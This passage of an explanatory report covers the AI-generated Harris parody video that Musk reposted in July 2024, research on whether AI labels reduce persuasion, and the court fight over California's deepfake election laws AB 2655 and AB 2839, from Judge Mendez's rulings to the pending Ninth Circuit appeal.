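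It is also unclear how much difference a label would have made. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from early July 2024, a few weeks before Musk's repost. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans short arguments, all written by the AI model GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model was the author, told another that a human policy expert was, and told a third nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support in the group given the AI label ended up within about a tenth of a point of support in the unlabelled group, although nearly 95% of those who saw the label believed it.

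This result applies poorly to the Harris video, though critics of labelling could cite it against Klobuchar and Public Citizen. Learning that a machine wrote an argument for paying athletes doesn't change how good the argument is, but the fake Harris's confessions are evidence about her only if she made them. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which people had weak opinions, and few Americans had weak opinions about a presidential candidate that summer.

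The label Musk left out identified the video as a parody, not as AI-generated. A "made with AI" label would not have told viewers that Harris never said these things, because a campaign could use a synthetic voice for words its candidate had approved. To find out what the omission changed, researchers would have to show the video to one group under Kohls's title and to another under Musk's caption, then ask both whether Harris had said those things. Nobody appears to have run that experiment.

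## Was the video legal, and what did California and the courts do?

On Sunday 28 July, two days after Musk's repost, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a screenshot of a news story about it on X. He wrote that it "should be illegal" to manipulate a voice in such an "ad", and promised to sign a bill within weeks to ban it. Musk replied that a "renowned world authority", an invented professor whose name was a crude pun, had "said parody is legal in America".

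The video was probably legal when Kohls posted it, as Newsom's "should be" implied. Congress had passed no statute on AI in campaign ads. The Associated Press reported at the time that more than a third of the states had their own rules on AI in elections, but these differed in what they banned and when they applied. California's existing law, from 2019, covered deceptive media about candidates only in the 60 days before an election, and it exempted satire and parody. Musk's repost came 102 days before the vote. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka still found no federal rules and no consensus among the states.

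Harris could have sued Kohls or Musk under older law, such as defamation. But the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that public figures cannot win damages for the distress a parody causes them unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. Harris would have had trouble persuading a court that reasonable viewers took the "deep state puppet" speech as fact, especially when Kohls's title labeled the video a parody. Musk's caption left out that label, which would have made her case slightly easier. Musk's joke that parody is legal in America was roughly right, although calling something a parody does not protect a fake that reasonable people would believe.

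### Did the video cause the laws?

Newsom signed two bills on deceptive election media, AB 2655 and AB 2839, on 17 September 2024. That day he announced that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California", according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). X Corp. takes him to mean AB 2655, which regulated platforms. AB 2839 fits his words better, since it applied to people who distribute deceptive media and took effect immediately.

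The bills that became AB 2655 and AB 2839 were already under way before Kohls made the video. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) cites a version of AB 2655 dated 14 February 2024, more than five months earlier. The state's findings in support of AB 2839 mentioned the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. In October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California wrote that the legislature had enacted AB 2839 in response to Kohls's Harris videos and other deepfakes, but this account came only two weeks after Kohls sued and drew heavily on his complaint. In its August 2025 order, the court wrote more loosely that the dangers of this "type" of media had motivated California.

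Legislators had proposed the laws for other reasons, but the video seems to have hastened them, and perhaps toughened them, in the final weeks of lawmaking. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents some of the plaintiffs, says legislators sped up AB 2655 after Newsom's July post. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace AB 2839's parody exemption with a labelling requirement. Both groups are arguing against the laws, but their account is plausible because a parody exemption would have undercut Newsom's promise.

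### What the two laws required

AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing, "with malice", an election communication that contained materially deceptive content. It defined such content as digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. A fake of a candidate was unlawful if it showed them saying or doing something they had not, and was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Other provisions covered fakes about election officials, elected officials and voting equipment. The law applied for the 120 days before any California election and, for most fakes that did not depict candidates, for 60 days afterwards.

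AB 2839 let anyone who received such content sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it. If the law had been in force in July, Musk could not have escaped liability just because Kohls made the video. Kohls could not have relied on the video's title either, because the law allowed parody only if the video itself carried a label disclosing the manipulation. A plaintiff would still have had to prove malice and show that a reasonable person would have believed the video was real.

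AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election media and answer each report within 36 hours. If the content met the law's conditions, the platform had to remove or label it within 72 hours. Which of the two was required depended mainly on how close the election was. Platforms also had to look for copies of anything they removed. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to order compliance, but could not claim damages.

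AB 2655 exempted parody without defining it, so X could have left Kohls's video up without a label if the company judged it to be parody. AB 2839 would have required Kohls to label the same video even if it was parody.

### The label that would not fit

AB 2839 required the label to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Kohls's ad already used prominent lettering, and he said a disclaimer of that size would not fit. Newsom's office argued that a label on the video would stay with it when people shared it.

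Musk's repost left out Kohls's title, which is good evidence for the point about sharing. But a small caption in the picture would have stayed with the video just as a large one would, so that point does not justify the size of the lettering. Kohls could have made room by shrinking his other text, but the state would then have been dictating how he designed his joke.

Judge John A. Mendez sided with Kohls in an October 2024 order. He found that the label would cover the entire frame and make the video "almost unviewable". He ruled it unconstitutional compelled speech because it forced satirists to deliver a message they would not otherwise choose and drowned out their own. He suggested that a narrower requirement might be lawful, and at that stage he left in force AB 2839's rule for audio-only fakes, which required a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end, and every two minutes in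 between.

His final ruling, in August 2025, was less favorable to labels. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quotes him as finding that the required disclaimers would "kill the joke", an objection that could also apply to small disclaimers. Kohls's title had already labeled the video a parody, apparently without spoiling it for those who enjoyed it. But Kohls chose that title himself, and the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what to disclose as well as what to say.

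### Kohls v. Bonta

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and its secretary of state, Shirley Weber, on Kohls's behalf on 17 September 2024, minutes after Newsom signed the bills. On 2 October, Mendez temporarily blocked all of AB 2839 except the audio-only rule, calling most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". California did not appeal, so it could not enforce the blocked provisions against deepfakes in the last month of the campaign.

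The court combined Kohls's case with later challenges from others, including X Corp., Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer. Rickert said she had wanted to repost the Harris parody but held back because of AB 2655, even though that law applied to platforms, not their users.

Mendez ruled on AB 2655 first, finding on 5 August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents states from holding platforms liable as publishers of what their users post. X Corp. sets out his reasoning from the court record. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, he said, and adding a label is like editing because it changes how the post appears. The reporting system depended on those two duties, so Section 230 barred it as well. He also found that it conflicted with a separate part of Section 230 that protects platforms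 that provide tools for restricting objectionable material.

The judgment of 20 August covered only X Corp. and Rumble, barring California from enforcing AB 2655 against them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that the creators had won too, but Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee instead got an agreement from the state not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 protects. Mendez therefore did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

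### Why AB 2839 failed

On 29 August, Mendez struck down all of AB 2839, including the audio-only rule he had earlier spared. American courts are most suspicious of laws that regulate speech based on its content. To defend such a law, a state must show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive way to act on it.

According to the August 2025 order, AB 2839 discriminated by singling out speech about candidates and elections. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, and it set looser rules for candidates and broadcasters than for satirists like Kohls.

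California's lawyers replied that AB 2839 resembled laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. They had some basis for this, since AB 2839 applied only to knowing distribution with malice, but it did not require anyone to have been harmed. Defamation law generally gives a claim to the person whose reputation has suffered, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient sue over content that was "reasonably likely" to do damage. It also did not require proof that someone relied on the lie, as a fraud claim does.

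The state did better in arguing that deepfakes threaten elections. Mendez accepted that it had a compelling interest in regulating them, citing the robocalls and evidence from California's expert that deepfakes can confuse people and lead some not to vote. The plaintiffs' expert, Christopher Lucas, was one of the researchers behind the 2020 deepfake experiments. Alliance Defending Freedom quotes evidence from the AB 2655 dispute in which Lucas called the concern about deepfakes' effects "speculative" and the state's expert conceded that research on viewers was limited.

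The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, filed a brief supporting California. It compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating government officials and using a person's likeness without permission. The argument was promising for Kohls's video because the video imitated a sitting vice president's voice, but the group conceded that AB 2839 covered more than those laws do.

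Mendez thought California had narrower options. It could ban false claims about when, where and how to vote, or allow lawsuits only by candidates harmed by a fake. The second option would have let Harris try to sue over the video, but not a viewer who simply disliked it. The state could also pay for public education about AI or rely on people to correct false speech.

California's expert objected that deepfakes spread too fast for government to counteract. Mendez found the plaintiffs' evidence more persuasive that Community Notes and Grok, an AI chatbot available on X, were already working as "scalable solutions". Musk's repost is some evidence against that view, since the accurate note that contributors proposed never appeared. But one failure does not prove that such corrections are useless, and California had to show that the alternatives would not work.

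### Would this video have broken the law?

Mendez also found AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague. According to X Corp, the state's lawyers would not say at a hearing whether Kohls's video was "materially deceptive content", only that one could argue it either way. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says Mendez took this as a sign that the law might cover more speech than people would expect. He also thought that the term "electoral prospects" gave people no workable standard for judging what was harmful.

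The lawyers' answer was embarrassing because Newsom had announced that a new law made the video illegal, but it fairly reflected the evidence. The law's definition depended on whether a reasonable person would mistake the video for a real recording, and nobody had tested how viewers understood the video. Still, Kohls needed to know before posting whether he could be sued, and the officials defending the law could not tell him.

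In his October 2024 order, Mendez called the video "Plaintiff's parody" and found that it was not an actual advertisement. He also said Kohls's videos contained demonstrably false information, as parodies can. He did not decide whether this video had deceived anyone. He struck down AB 2839 for its effect on speech in general, so he did not need to decide whether Kohls or Musk would have been liable under it.

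Kohls and state legislator Mary Franson filed a similar suit against Minnesota's deepfake law in September 2024. The Babylon Bee has also brought a case in Hawaii.

### The appeal

California appealed on 19 September 2025. In January 2026 Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The plaintiffs filed their answers on 11 March. In their briefs in the appeal, No. 25-6138, the parties dispute the ruling on AB 2655, not the one on AB 2839.

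Bonta argues that AB 2655 gives platforms no editorial choice and so does not treat them as publishers. Once someone reports a deepfake that meets the law's conditions, he says, the platform must remove or label it, but it need not search for deepfakes on its own initiative. X Corp. answers that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choice. It also points out that platforms would still have to judge whether each reported post was deceptive, and that the law required them to look for copies of deepfakes they had removed.

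X Corp. has the stronger argument under precedent because the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly treated decisions about removing users' posts as publishing. The first version of AB 2655 included a clause preserving Section 230 immunity, but California legislators deleted it in March 2024. A Senate committee later warned that the bill would probably face a challenge under Section 230.

The plaintiffs other than X Corp. also ask the Ninth Circuit to find that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, which would give it another reason to uphold the injunction. If the court throws out the Section 230 judgment, California's agreement with Kohls and the other creators not to enforce the law will end.
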